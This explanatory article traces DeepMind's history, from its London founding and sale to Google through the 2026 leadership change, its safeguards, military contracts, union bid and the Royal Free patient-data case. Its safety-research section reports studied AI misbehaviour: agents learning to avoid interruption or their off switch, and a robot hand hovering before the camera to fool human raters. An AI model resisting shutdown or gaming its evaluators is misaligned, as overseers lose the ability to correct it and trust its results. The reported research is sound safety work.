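# DeepMind in London and its ties to the British state

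## How did DeepMind begin in London, and who controls it now?

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind, an artificial intelligence laboratory, in London in 2010. Google bought it in January 2014. In April 2023, Google merged it with Google Brain, a research group at Google's Californian headquarters, to form Google DeepMind. Its ultimate owner is Alphabet, the holding company that has owned Google since 2015.

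The laboratory became known for AlphaGo, a program that beat one of the world's best players of the board game Go in 2016, and for AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins and earned Hassabis a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in chemistry. Most people now encounter its work through Gemini, the family of models behind Google's chatbot and the AI answers in Google's search engine. Hassabis has also advised the British government on AI, and the company signed a memorandum of understanding with the government in December 2025. The value of such ties to Britain depends partly on who runs the laboratory and where they run it from.

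### The founders and their first money

Hassabis grew up in north London as a chess prodigy and wrote video games for a living before university. He opened his own games studio in 1998, closed it in 2005, and then began a doctorate in neuroscience at University College London (UCL). The journalist Hodson presents these as deliberate steps in *DeepMind and Google*, a 2019 article for 1843 magazine. A Go player who taught him at Cambridge recalled that Hassabis, at 20, had already worked out what he needed to have in place before going into AI.

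Hassabis met Legg, a New Zealander, at UCL. Both were preoccupied with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning an AI system able to do the full range of human mental work. Legg became the company's chief scientist. Suleyman, a friend from Hassabis's school years, built up its practical projects in energy and health care, and left for a job at Google at the end of 2019. Hassabis (2019) announced the move in *From unlikely start-up to major scientific organisation*.

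In 2010, when AGI was an unfashionable aim, Hassabis proposed to pursue it by borrowing the brain's general methods, such as the way it seems to learn by replaying experiences during sleep. Some researchers had tried to write down all the rules that a thinking machine would need, which he thought too crude. Others wanted to copy the brain's physical wiring, which he thought was the wrong level to work at, like trying to understand a spreadsheet program by examining transistors. Much of DeepMind's early work followed from his approach, with programs that learned games by playing them over and over and keeping what worked.

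Hodson dates the official founding to 15 November 2010, though the company's first accounts start on 23 September and give its former name as Friars 2022 Limited. In August 2010 Hassabis spoke at the Singularity Summit in San Francisco, a conference for people who expected machines to overtake human intelligence. He went mainly to get a minute with Peter Thiel, the American investor who funded the conference. According to the newsletter Millicosm's *Book Review* of *The Infinity Machine*, Sebastian Mallaby's 2026 biography of Hassabis, Legg knew the conference crowd and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky made the introduction. Thiel put in £1.4 million of the £2 million that DeepMind raised. Elon Musk and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, also invested.

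Thiel had doubts about the location. According to another *Book Review* of Mallaby's biography, in the newsletter AI Book Review, he said that investing in AI in Britain was like investing in Cambodia. Hassabis saw the location as an advantage. In *Silicon Valley has no monopoly on AI brainpower*, Ahmed (2026) reports him saying that American companies were overlooking London's talent and that he expected to have the field to himself for "about four or five years". He also gave a less commercial reason, that the people who build AI should not all come from "20 square miles of the U.S." Hassabis was explaining a success long after the event, but his hiring argument holds up. Hodson found that many early recruits came from Europe, where Google and Facebook were not yet looking. They worked in an attic on Russell Square, across the road from UCL.

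### The sale to Google

By January 2014, DeepMind had at least 50 staff and had raised more than $50 million, Silicon UK reported when the sale became public. Hodson's £2 million can therefore only be its earliest funding. Hassabis turned down a higher offer from Facebook's founder, Mark Zuckerberg, according to Fortune (2026).

Something other than price must have decided the sale to Google. Hassabis spent much of 2013 negotiating with the company, and by Hodson's account they agreed that DeepMind would get Google's cash and computing power but run as a separate entity and stay in London. They also agreed to create an ethics board with authority over any AGI that DeepMind might build, which was meant to keep the most important technology out of Google's sole control.

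Hodson thought DeepMind did not have to sell, because it had plenty of cash and Hassabis had sketched a plan to pay for research by designing games. Mallaby's biography, as summarised in *Book review* on the forum LessWrong, describes more financial strain. By its account, Thiel had stopped investing by late 2012 because he found the company too expensive and too mainstream, money was getting tight, and Hassabis disliked the time that fundraising took from science. Mallaby's version deserves more weight, since he interviewed Hassabis for over 30 hours, while Hodson, whom Hassabis refused to see, relied mostly on anonymous sources. The two accounts are largely compatible, though, since a company can have enough cash for 50 salaries but not nearly enough for the computers it expects to need.

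The price is still uncertain. Google declined to confirm one, so the published figures rest on what unnamed people told reporters. News agencies on the day gave $400 million to $500 million. Other reports went up to $650 million, and Hodson later settled on $600 million. The £400 million often given in Britain is roughly the $650 million figure converted to pounds, at that month's rate of about $1.65 to the pound. The remaining differences are real, and may come partly from whether reporters counted deferred pay, since the founders and early employees had to stay for some years to collect everything they were due. Even the lowest figure was large for a company with so little to sell. The Royal Academy of Engineering's profile *Dr Demis Hassabis FREng* calls the purchase Google's largest European acquisition up to then.

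DeepMind's accounts for 2017 show that it spent £200 million on staff alone, billed other Alphabet companies £54 million for its services, and lost £282 million. Google's financial backing surely let its scientists pursue open-ended research without worrying much about revenue, as Axios reported in *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race* (2026). It also made it hard for DeepMind to manage without Google, as Hassabis and Suleyman found when they spent three years trying to take the company back out.

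### From research laboratory to maker of Gemini

For nine years Google ran two AI laboratories, DeepMind in London and Brain in Mountain View, California. As late as December 2019 Hassabis described DeepMind as a "scientific organisation" that published hundreds of papers a year. It also did work for Google, such as forecasting wind power and recommending apps, but this was a sideline.

OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in late 2022 ended that arrangement. Google's managers feared for the search business and declared a "code red" (Nolan, 2026, *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*). Google merged DeepMind with its Brain research group on 20 April 2023. Alba and Love (2023), in *Playing catch up in A.I., Google merges its DeepMind and Brain research*, described the merger as Google's latest move to keep from falling behind.

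Google gave a similar explanation. In his message to staff, in *Google DeepMind*, Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google and Alphabet, presented the merger as a way to speed up progress. Hassabis's memo called for "greater speed" and simpler decisions, and promised "breakthroughs and products across Google and Alphabet" (Google DeepMind, 2023). Products had become central to the laboratory's work. The merger also offered a way to end a rivalry between the two laboratories, which The Next Web noted at the time.

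Hassabis took charge of the combined unit and now led Google's Californian researchers as well as his own, which on paper was a win for London. But he had also become responsible for a product on which the parent company's main business depended, so Google was unlikely to leave him alone as it had when his laboratory was working on Go. A year later, in Google's *Building for our AI future*, Pichai announced a further consolidation of teams and credited earlier mergers with speeding up Gemini. By August 2026 the Gemini app had more than 950 million monthly users, and Hassabis was calling his unit the "AI engine room of Google".

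Gemini 3 beat its rivals in late 2025, and this time OpenAI declared the code red. Google then fell behind again. Nolan reports that its next large model, Gemini 3.5 Pro, missed three release dates in 2026, and that engineers blamed Google's failure the summer before to prioritize coding, which had become one of the most profitable uses of AI. *Google shifts AI power to California in race against Anthropic, OpenAI* (2026), a Bloomberg story in The Straits Times, reports that researchers had kept working on separate continents after the merger, which complicated decisions and frustrated people in both places.

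### The change of August 2026

On 5 August 2026 Hassabis stepped down as chief executive. According to the messages he and Pichai sent to staff, which Google published as *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, he became chair of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet, and continued to lead Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug discovery company. Koray Kavukcuoglu, previously the unit's chief technology officer, took over as senior vice president, reporting to Pichai. He oversees Gemini, frontier research, and the teams for the Gemini app and for developers. Kavukcuoglu has been at DeepMind for 13 years and started its deep learning team. He moved from London to Mountain View earlier in 2026.

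Google named no new chief executive, as Nolan (2026) noted on the day in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*. Some staff took the lower title as a sign that the once-independent unit counted for less inside Google, according to Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle*.

Hassabis seems to have less power as chair than he would in a company whose board hires and fires the chief executive. He wrote that he was handing over his "day-to-day operational responsibilities", would work with Pichai on "strategic and global AGI matters", and would "advise" Kavukcuoglu and the other leaders. Pichai also wrote of advising. Neither man described a decision that the chair could take or block. Hassabis may still have great influence, as a founder and Nobel laureate whom Pichai evidently wants to keep, but it now depends on others taking his advice.

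Three engineers at Google DeepMind told Nolan, on condition of anonymity, that the reshuffle moved power from London to Mountain View. They said that losing its chief executive without a replacement also drew the laboratory further into the rest of the company. One called it a "small step, but gradually continuing the trend". A Google spokesperson told Nolan that power was not shifting and that the company remained committed to its London presence. The spokesperson said that Hassabis and much of the leadership would stay there, and that the unit would keep separate leadership and research autonomy under Kavukcuoglu.

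Three engineers are a small sample, and they spoke when morale was low. But the strongest evidence for their case comes from Pichai himself, who wrote in his memo that the person who runs Gemini reports directly to him. The Straits Times also reports that many of the leaders driving Gemini are now together in California, including Sebastian Borgeaud, who heads a key coding project and also moved from Britain. Google's statement can still be true, because it concerns where senior people are based, but the engineers have the stronger case on who makes decisions about Gemini.

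The date may matter less than the headlines suggested. The Information argued that the news "doesn't mean much" because Kavukcuoglu had in effect been running the laboratory already. *Demis Hassabis was shifting away from DeepMind CEO duties for a year* (Albergotti, 2026) cites two people familiar with Hassabis's thinking, who said that he had been passing Gemini to Kavukcuoglu for at least a year, that nobody forced him out, and that he had never got much satisfaction from being a technology executive. *Google moved its AI power to California. Kavukcuoglu now holds it* (Constantin, 2026) gives some reason to doubt the last claim. It reports that Hassabis demanded and won more control after an embarrassing failure of Google's image generator in 2024. Someone who disliked running things would be unlikely to ask for that, although he could have changed his mind in two years. If Albergotti's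 sources are right about the handover, day-to-day control of Gemini was already leaving London before anyone announced it.

DeepMind still has a large laboratory in London. Hassabis works from its new offices there, Platform 37, and in April 2026 he spoke of "a big base here and thousands of researchers", which is the best available figure, though imprecise. In May 2026 a group of London employees began a union drive. John Jumper, who shared the Nobel Prize with Hassabis, has left for Anthropic, as have two other London-based veterans of AlphaFold, Jonas Adler and Alexander Pritzel. David Silver, one of DeepMind's most senior researchers, left to start Ineffable Intelligence with $1.1 billion in seed money. Simon Bouton, who oversees the operational staff, was reported in August to be planning a move to CuspAI, another London start-up.

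### Could Britain have stopped the sale, or undo it?

No regulator examined the purchase in 2014, and it is doubtful that one could have under the law of the time. The Enterprise Act 2002 let the competition authorities review a merger if the target's turnover in Britain was above £70 million, or if the two companies together would supply at least a quarter of some kind of goods or services in the country. DeepMind was living on its investors' money, and its turnover was far below £70 million. To apply the second test, an official would have had to name something that both DeepMind and Google supplied. Ministers could intervene on grounds of national security, but only if the merger passed one of the two tests, with a narrow exception for certain defence contractors.

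The second test is more flexible than it looks. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) later used it to make Facebook's owner sell Giphy, a library of animated images with no revenue in Britain. A determined authority might have tried something similar with DeepMind. The Act would generally have given it four months from the time the deal was completed and made public. It would also have had to show that the purchase harmed competition, which in 2014 would have meant predicting a market that did not exist yet.

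Parliament has since given ministers much stronger powers. Under the National Security and Investment Act 2021, they can examine a purchase of almost any size, attach conditions to it, block it, or order the buyer to unwind it. AI is one of 17 fields in which a buyer must notify the government before completing many kinds of deal. Ministers could now stop a foreign company from buying a company like the young DeepMind on security grounds. But the Act covers only deals made on or after 12 November 2020, almost seven years after Google bought DeepMind.

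The merger with Brain came after that date, but it is a poor candidate because Alphabet already owned both laboratories. Ministers also have only six months to act once they learn of a deal, and Google announced this one publicly in April 2023. The reshuffle of August 2026 changed the managers, whereas the Act covers changes in who controls a company or an asset.

Competition law leaves one slower way to force a sale. After a full market investigation, the CMA can order a company to sell part of its business, however long the company has owned it. The CMA would have to find that Alphabet's ownership of Google DeepMind harms competition in a British market. Wanting the laboratory back under British control would not be a valid reason. It would also be difficult to separate the London researchers from their Californian colleagues and from the Google computers on which they train their models.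 The 2021 Act is more likely to matter if Alphabet ever sells the London company or transfers its technology to a new owner, because ministers could then review that deal as a new one.

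## Which safeguards did the founders seek, and what became of them?

The ethics board was the first of several safeguards DeepMind's founders sought. They also reportedly secured a ban on military use when they sold the company, and later tried but failed to win legal independence. Meanwhile, Legg built a group of researchers to work on the technical side of the same problem.

### The conditions of 2014

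The ethics board was based on a contract called the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement. According to Hodson, who revealed it in 2019, senior barristers in London drew it up, and DeepMind and Google signed it the year before the purchase. His article clearly states that the agreement put DeepMind's "core AGI technology, whenever it may be created" under the board's control, though later accounts contradict each other on this point and some name Google. He also writes that the wider arrangement stopped Google from unilaterally taking over DeepMind's intellectual property.

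This right was strong on paper, because Google would own DeepMind but could not take its most valuable product without the board's consent. It covered only AGI, though, so the board had no say over a Go program or a tool for cooling data centres. Neither company has published the contract, and it is unclear who would have decided that a system had become AGI. Hodson's description of the terms depends on one anonymous person familiar with the deal. A second source told him that all three founders sat on the board, whose membership was secret. DeepMind would not answer his detailed questions about the agreement.

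Hassabis's own comments are some evidence for the bar on military use. In 2025, a Time interviewer said that he had signed a contract in 2014 barring Google from using DeepMind's technology for military purposes, and asked whether he had compromised. Hassabis said he had not, because the world had become more dangerous and the company needed to work with governments. He did not dispute that the promise had existed. Its exact wording is still unknown, so outsiders cannot tell whether it had an end date or whether Google could change it.

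The ethics board's only known meeting took place in August 2015 at SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company. Musk seemed a natural overseer because he shared the founders' worries about AGI, but four months later he and Sam Altman launched OpenAI as a rival laboratory. Anyone who knew enough about AGI to oversee DeepMind, and had enough money and standing to resist Google, was also well placed to compete with DeepMind. Google had little reason to share its plans with such people, and the board did not yet have any AGI to govern.

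### Project Mario

Hassabis and Suleyman then sought a stronger safeguard. Mallaby's biography describes their attempt to make DeepMind independent, known as Project Mario. The creation of Alphabet in 2015 gave them an opportunity, because the new company was supposed to own a group of separately run businesses.

One design was a board with three members from DeepMind, three from Alphabet and three independents. If it decided by simple majority, Alphabet would need at least two of the independents to overrule DeepMind, so the independents could settle a dispute between the two companies. They could not block anything on which DeepMind and Alphabet agreed, because those two would have six of the nine votes. The design guarded against Google's commercial pressure much better than against a mistake that the founders and Google made together.

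The founders also planned to turn DeepMind into a company limited by guarantee, a form many British charities use. Such a company has no shares, only members, who promise to pay a small sum, often £1, if it fails, and who usually choose its directors. Nobody could have bought DeepMind in this form, and Alphabet could no longer have given it orders as its owner. Alphabet would have had only the rights a contract gave it, and DeepMind's directors could have refused any use of its technology that the contract did not cover.

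The planned company would have no shares to sell, so it needed a patron. Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, pledged $1 billion, which gave the founders an alternative to Alphabet. At the rate DeepMind was losing money in 2017, the pledge would have run out in under three years.

A 2018 term sheet, which set out the main points of a possible agreement, provided for $15 billion from Alphabet over ten years. That is $1.5 billion a year, roughly four times DeepMind's 2017 loss. The money would have let DeepMind keep growing while it became a separate legal entity.

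The talks collapsed, and Pichai refused to let DeepMind go. He probably objected that Alphabet would pay for the research and carry the risk while giving up the power to direct it. Pichai had also been saying since 2016 that Google was becoming an "AI first" company, so the founders were asking to take DeepMind out just as its work became more central to Google's business. They could have replied that this was why someone other than Google should have a say, but they had already sold the company, and Alphabet could refuse. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that Hassabis had told staff in April that the effort was over.

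Hassabis told Mallaby that he had wanted the project to provide safety arrangements that did not depend on trust, but had since come to think them unrealistic. He said of a governance board that "it probably wouldn't do the right thing when it came to the crunch". He decided instead to earn Google's trust and be part of the discussion when safety questions came up.

His point about boards is reasonable, given what happened at SpaceX, but it is also convenient for someone who had just lost the negotiation. An executive involved in the decisions faces the same pressure as a board member, and has a salary and colleagues to lose. The approach also makes the safeguard depend on one person's influence, and Hassabis gave up day-to-day control of the laboratory in August 2026.

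### The early safety team

Legg was worried about advanced AI before DeepMind existed. In his 2008 doctoral thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence*, he wrote that a superintelligent machine would come close to "absolute power", and that careful preparation might avert disaster. Few AI researchers took such concerns seriously then.

DeepMind's safety researchers began publishing in 2016. One of them, Laurent Orseau, wrote *Safely Interruptible Agents* that year with Stuart Armstrong of the University of Oxford. Jan Leike and Victoria Krakovna also joined the laboratory in 2016, and Geoffrey Irving came from OpenAI in 2019.

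Orseau and Armstrong studied what happens when people repeatedly interrupt a machine that learns from rewards. Suppose a robot can either sort boxes indoors or fetch them from outside, and its owner switches it off and carries it in whenever it rains. These interruptions reduce the robot's reward for outdoor work, so it may learn to stay inside. In a worse case, a machine could learn to stop people from reaching the off switch.

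Orseau and Armstrong found that whether a machine learns to avoid interruptions depends on how it learns. Q-learning, a standard method, values each action by assuming that the machine will make the best available choice next. An interruption changes what the machine does but not this estimate, so in the long run it learns to behave as if nobody would interrupt it. Another method, Sarsa, uses the action that actually came next, including any that a person forced on the machine, so it can learn to avoid interruptions. A small change to Sarsa prevents this. The proofs require the machine to keep exploring enough, and they cover only habits learned from repeated interruptions, not the harder problem of a machine that understands what an off switch is and plans around it.

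*AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), by Leike, Krakovna, Orseau, Legg and others, turned such worries into tests. It contains eight small grid worlds, each built around one kind of failure. In one, a box blocks the way to the goal, and the shortest route pushes it into a corner from which nobody can retrieve it. The program receives a reward for reaching the goal, while a hidden score also counts the damage. The researchers tried two of the leading learning programs of the time. Neither solved the set satisfactorily, which is unsurprising because they had no access to the hidden score. Designers of real systems also leave things out of the reward, and the tests gave researchers a way to measure the gap between what a program is rewarded for and what its designers want.

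### Learning from human preferences

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), by Paul Christiano, Leike, Legg, Dario Amodei and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind, is the most influential of the early papers. It deals with goals that people can recognise but cannot easily write as a formula, such as a good backflip.

The learning program, or agent, starts by acting more or less at random. A person watches two clips of its behaviour, each a second or two long, and picks the better one, calls them equal or declines to choose. A second program, the reward model, then learns to score each moment of behaviour to fit these choices. If the scores in two clips add up to A and B, the model predicts that a person will prefer the first with probability $e^A/(e^A+e^B)$. A lead of one point means a 73% chance, and a lead of three points about 95%. Training adjusts the scores until the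 predictions match the choices people made.

Meanwhile, the agent learns to maximise its score from the reward model. As it improves, it produces new kinds of behaviour, and people compare clips of those too. The system mostly selects pairs for which several copies of the reward model give differing predictions, because comparing those is likely to be most informative.

The researchers tested this on eight simulated robot tasks and seven Atari games. With about 700 comparisons, the robots came close to the results of ordinary training with the true score. The Atari games took about 5,500 comparisons from people, and the results were more mixed. In the driving game Enduro, the agent did better than one trained on the game's own score, apparently because people gave it credit for small steps towards overtaking. In Q*bert, it failed to get past the first level. A simulated one-legged robot learned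 to do backflips from about 900 comparisons, which a person made in less than an hour. People judged less than 1% of what the agents did.

That saving made the method practical but left a weakness. The agent learns to score highly on the reward model, which reflects only what people noticed in short clips. OpenAI described a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball but instead learned to hover between the ball and the camera, so that it only looked as if it was grasping. Continued feedback also mattered. When the researchers stopped collecting new comparisons during training, an agent playing Pong learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which produced endless rallies.

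OpenAI later used the same approach, now called reinforcement learning from human feedback, to train the language models behind ChatGPT. Safety work that DeepMind helped to fund contributed to the product that pushed Google to merge its two laboratories in 2023.

These papers date from a period when the systems being studied played games. Leike left for OpenAI in 2021. In 2025 and 2026 the safety researchers have worked mainly on large language models. They study how to monitor a model's written reasoning for signs of deception and how to interpret its internal workings, and they help test new models for dangerous abilities under the company's Frontier Safety Framework.

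### The weapons pledge and the Pentagon

In 2018 DeepMind and its three founders signed a public pledge not to take part in or support the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without human intervention. Google adopted its own AI principles the same year, after thousands of employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme to use AI in drone operations. The principles ruled out AI for weapons and for surveillance that violated international norms.

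Google removed both prohibitions on 4 February 2025, and Hassabis co-wrote the post announcing the new principles. He told Time that "nothing's changed about our principles", since a project's benefits still had to substantially outweigh the risk of harm. That is difficult to accept, because Google can now weigh case by case projects that the old principles ruled out regardless of their benefits.

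*UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Google agreed in late April 2026 to let the US Department of Defense use Gemini on classified networks for "any lawful purpose". OpenAI, xAI and others accepted similar terms. Anthropic refused, and the Pentagon ordered the military and its contractors to stop using Anthropic's products. Google's contract reportedly contains a statement that its AI should not be used for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. But it also reportedly gives Google no right to veto lawful government decisions, so these limits are closer to a statement of intent than to a safeguard.

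A Google spokeswoman defended the agreement in a statement to The New York Times, reproduced in Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026). She said Google was proud to support national security alongside other AI companies and remained committed to the same limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons.

More than 600 Google employees had signed a letter against the deal. Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind in California, drafted a 25-page alternative in which he proposed a seven-person body to review military contracts. Under his plan, Google could overrule the body but would have to disclose this in a yearly report to its AI staff. By Turner's account, Hassabis passed the proposal to two senior policy staff, who had not assessed it by the time Google signed. Turner then resigned.

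One of Turner's objections concerns the safety team's methods. Google can check a model's reasoning for signs of deception when the model runs on Google's computers, but presumably not when it runs on a classified military network, and Turner doubted that the military would have trained people to do it instead. Google does sometimes turn down military work. Bloomberg reported that in February 2026, after an internal ethics review, it left a $100 million Pentagon contest for controlling drone swarms. But reviewers can only reject uses that the customer has disclosed, and "any lawful purpose" covers many that Google may never hear about.

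### The union bid

Some London employees had started to organise when Google dropped the weapons pledge, and the Pentagon deal led them to go public. In early May 2026 they asked Google to recognise the Communication Workers Union (CWU) and Unite as their representatives. They wanted Google to restore the pledge and stop the Israeli and US militaries from using its AI. They also asked for an independent ethics body and the right to refuse work on moral grounds. The founders had sought a similar body in 2014, but the employees' version would also cover existing technology.

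The CWU said that 98% of its members at DeepMind who voted had backed the bid. As Nolan pointed out, the wider staff had not voted, so the figure is little guide to opinion across the laboratory. Google declined to recognise the unions voluntarily on 20 May but offered to meet them through Acas, the public conciliation service, according to Alliance News' *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (2026).

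Those talks went badly, and on 12 November the unions applied to the Central Arbitration Committee, the public body that can order a ballot on recognition. A CWU official said Google had sent human resources staff to treat the talks as a "box-ticking exercise". Google DeepMind replied that it had "acted in good faith from the outset" and had listened to employees who wanted a union and those who did not, Bot Mutiny reports, citing WIRED. Google has been more accommodating to another union, Prospect. *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters*, by Stan (2026), reports that Google will let Prospect recruit in its British offices under a new workplace access law.

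Another resignation, by Sofia Liguori, a research engineer in London, added to the pressure. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) reports that she stopped working the day after the Pentagon deal became public, using sick leave and holiday. She formally resigned on 20 October and then spoke out, although her contract banned her for life from disparaging the company. *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (Breese, 2026) reports that in early November a Google executive told British staff the company would not enforce this clause against people who criticise it after leaving. This may prove to be the most concrete concession of the dispute, because former employees can now speak more freely about military work.

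At the start of December, staff were still waiting for a ballot. *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026), an article sympathetic to the campaign, says the unions need more votes for than against and would then represent about 1,200 people. WIRED put the figure at about 1,000.

Winning recognition would not give the unions a say over military contracts. Google DeepMind argues that they could bargain only over pay, hours and holidays, and British law does not require an employer to negotiate on anything else after recognition of this kind. The unions could negotiate on other subjects only if Google agreed. The organisers' best hope is that Google would rather agree than lose researchers it cannot easily replace. Steinhorn reports that the company already worries about people leaving.

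## How have DeepMind and Hassabis worked with the British state?

DeepMind's first large project with a British public body was a hospital app, which led to a regulator's investigation and a lawsuit that ran until December 2024. Hassabis's dealings with ministers have caused less trouble, but they raise the question of whether the head of an AI laboratory can give the government disinterested advice about AI.

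### The Royal Free agreement

In July 2015 DeepMind began working with the Royal Free London NHS Foundation Trust, which runs hospitals in north London for the National Health Service (NHS). Clinicians there had approached the company about acute kidney injury, sudden damage to the kidneys that affects 13–18% of people admitted to hospital. It causes few symptoms at first, and doctors detect it mainly through blood tests for creatinine, a waste product that healthy kidneys remove. In a busy hospital, an important result can go unread among hundreds of others.

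DeepMind built a phone app called Streams to bring those results to a specialist's attention. It used a standard NHS formula, which compares a patient's latest creatinine level with earlier ones and raises an alert if the level has climbed too far. The specialist received the alert with details of the patient's previous conditions. The app contained no AI, as the DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel (2018) pointed out, although DeepMind hoped to add some later.

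The trust gave DeepMind partial but identifiable records of about 1.6 million patients to test Streams. According to Inside Privacy, a legal blog, the records included people treated in the previous five years, and the agreement of 30 September 2015 was with Google UK Limited, an affiliate of DeepMind. Nobody asked the patients for permission; the trust relied on implied consent, the principle that someone who accepts treatment also accepts that the people providing it will see their records.

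Most patients would expect a nurse to read their chart, but they probably wouldn't expect a technology company to use it to test an app. Royal Free London (2016) maintained that Streams was a form of direct care, and that DeepMind used the data only for that purpose and under the trust's ultimate control. It made this argument in a letter to Fiona Caldicott, the National Data Guardian, who advises the health service on confidentiality. There was also a practical reason to share old records, because any patient might develop kidney injury and the formula needs earlier results for comparison. But the formula uses results from only the past year, and most of the 1.6 million people would never have needed an alert.

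Hodson, then at New Scientist, revealed the scale of the transfer in April 2016. The privacy campaign group medConfidential complained to Caldicott and the Information Commissioner that June, according to its *Google DeepMind deal with the Royal Free Hospital broke the law* (2017). Caldicott advised the Commissioner that implied consent was the wrong legal basis, because patients would not reasonably have expected this use of their records.

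The Commissioner, Elizabeth Denham, ruled on 3 July 2017 that the trust had failed to comply with the Data Protection Act. ICO's *Royal Free* (2017) lists several shortcomings, including that the trust had not adequately told patients about the test. The law firm HSF Kramer (2017) counted failures under at least four of the Act's eight principles. National Law Review's *ICO Rules UK Hospital-DeepMind Trial Failed to Comply* (2017) reports that Denham also rejected the argument from direct care and doubted that the test needed so many records. She asked the trust to establish a proper legal basis, assess the effect on privacy and commission an audit. She imposed no fine, and the law firm A&O Shearman notes that the trust could keep using Streams while it made the changes.

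Denham ruled against the trust alone. She treated it as the "data controller", the body that decides why and how to use personal data, and DeepMind as a "data processor" that followed the trust's instructions. The law then placed the duties on controllers. Calling DeepMind a processor is a little awkward, since it had designed the app and surely knew more than the trust about what data the app needed. But a lawyer chosen by DeepMind's independent reviewers reached the same view as Denham, and no regulator found that DeepMind itself had broken the law.

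DeepMind accepted some blame. In *The Information Commissioner, the Royal Free, and what we've learned*, Suleyman and King (2017) wrote that the company had underestimated the complexity of the NHS and its rules on patient data, and had been wrong not to publicise the work at the start. They also pointed out that nobody had questioned the security of the data. By then the original contract had been terminated. A letter from the trust's medical director, Powis (2016), dates the termination and two new agreements with DeepMind to 10 November 2016.

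The law firm Linklaters carried out the audit, which Royal Free London published in 2018, and concluded that the hospital trust's use of Streams was lawful. The audit did not overturn Denham's ruling on the earlier testing. Caldicott disagreed with one of its key arguments, about how to judge whether a hospital has breached a patient's confidence. She thought the patient's reasonable expectations should decide it.

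### What the app achieved, and the patients' lawsuit

DeepMind's early evidence for Streams was feedback from nurses, including that it saved them up to two hours a day. In 2019, Connell and colleagues published an evaluation comparing emergency patients with kidney injury before and after the Royal Free introduced the app. They used a hospital without the app as a control. Staff at the Royal Free recognised kidney injury faster, but there was no sudden improvement in kidney recovery rates, survival or length of stay. Recovery rates did improve gradually, but not by significantly more than at the other hospital.

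A companion study found that the average cost of an admission fell by about £2,000, not counting the cost of the technology. The trust had introduced a specialist response team and a treatment protocol along with Streams, so it is hard to know how much of any benefit came from the app. It seems to have been useful for getting information to doctors, but the evidence that patients ended up healthier is much weaker.

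Andrew Prismall, a former Royal Free patient, sued Google and DeepMind for misuse of private information on behalf of all 1.6 million people. He used a representative action, in which one person sues for everyone with the same interest without their having to join. This allows very large claims, but the claim must succeed for every member of the group. According to UK Human Rights Blog's *Misuse of private information* (2024), the judge must therefore consider the "lowest common denominator", the patient with the weakest case.

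The claim failed to meet this requirement because some people's records might have contained very little, or only facts that they had already made public. The High Court threw out the case in May 2023, and the Court of Appeal upheld that decision in *Prismall -v- Google UK Limited and another* on 11 December 2024. According to Morrison Foerster's *All Class, No Action*, the case failed because it did not show that every patient had a realistic prospect of proving a reasonable expectation of privacy and more than a trivial intrusion. The case never went to trial, so no court decided whether the companies had wronged the patients whose records were more revealing. Any of those patients could have sued individually, but the legal costs would probably have been far higher than the damages.

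### The review panel for DeepMind Health

DeepMind announced a panel of unpaid outside reviewers when it launched its health division in February 2016. Suleyman and King later said they had invited the reviewers "long before any regulatory or media criticism". The Science Media Centre dates the invitation to June 2016, which would be after Hodson's article. Julian Huppert, a former MP, chaired the nine-member panel, which included Richard Horton, the editor of The Lancet.

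Unlike the secret ethics board of 2014, this panel worked in public. Its members had broad access to the division's work, signed no non-disclosure agreements, and could hire outside experts at DeepMind's expense. DeepMind required only that they publish a report every year. But they could not stop a project, and under rules agreed by 2018 the company's head of applied AI made the final decision on new members.

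The DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel (2017) published its first report two days after Denham's ruling. The reviewers had commissioned a security test, which found only minor weaknesses, and they criticised the original Royal Free agreement as unclear. Digital Health News' *DeepMind Health told to change its public perception* (2017) quotes their finding that, as far as they could establish, DeepMind Health did not share its data with Google, but they warned that the public might not believe this.

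In their second report, the reviewers asked how DeepMind Health planned to make money and whether hospitals could become locked into its systems. They also asked what would happen to its promises if Alphabet gave it different orders or a new chief executive took over. They urged DeepMind to find ways to make its public commitments last through such changes, even where the law did not require it to keep them. King (2018) praised their "robust challenges" in *DeepMind Health Response to Independent Reviewers' Report 2018*.

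In November 2018, DeepMind announced that the Streams team would move to Google. It disbanded the panel, saying that a body designed for a British project was unlikely to suit a global one. The transfer finished in September 2019, after hospitals had agreed new contracts with Google. In 2021, Google said it would discontinue the app.

DeepMind could fairly say that hospitals still controlled their records and that the contracts still limited what Google could do with them. There is no evidence that Google used the records for advertising. But the reviewers had identified the weakness that ended their work, which was that their panel depended on the company's support. Although the panel could embarrass DeepMind, it could not survive a reorganisation that DeepMind's owner preferred.

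### Hassabis's roles and honours

Later in June 2018, after that second report, the government named Hassabis as an adviser to its new Office for Artificial Intelligence, his clearest formal appointment. The office was a joint unit of two departments, responsible for carrying out the government's plan to develop the AI industry. Hassabis was to give it expert advice and had no power to make policy. The office has since become part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT).

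In March 2020, as the pandemic reached Britain, Hassabis attended the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE), which advises ministers in a crisis. The official list of participants described him as a data scientist attending in a personal capacity. SAGE invites different experts to different meetings, so attending is more like giving evidence than holding a post.

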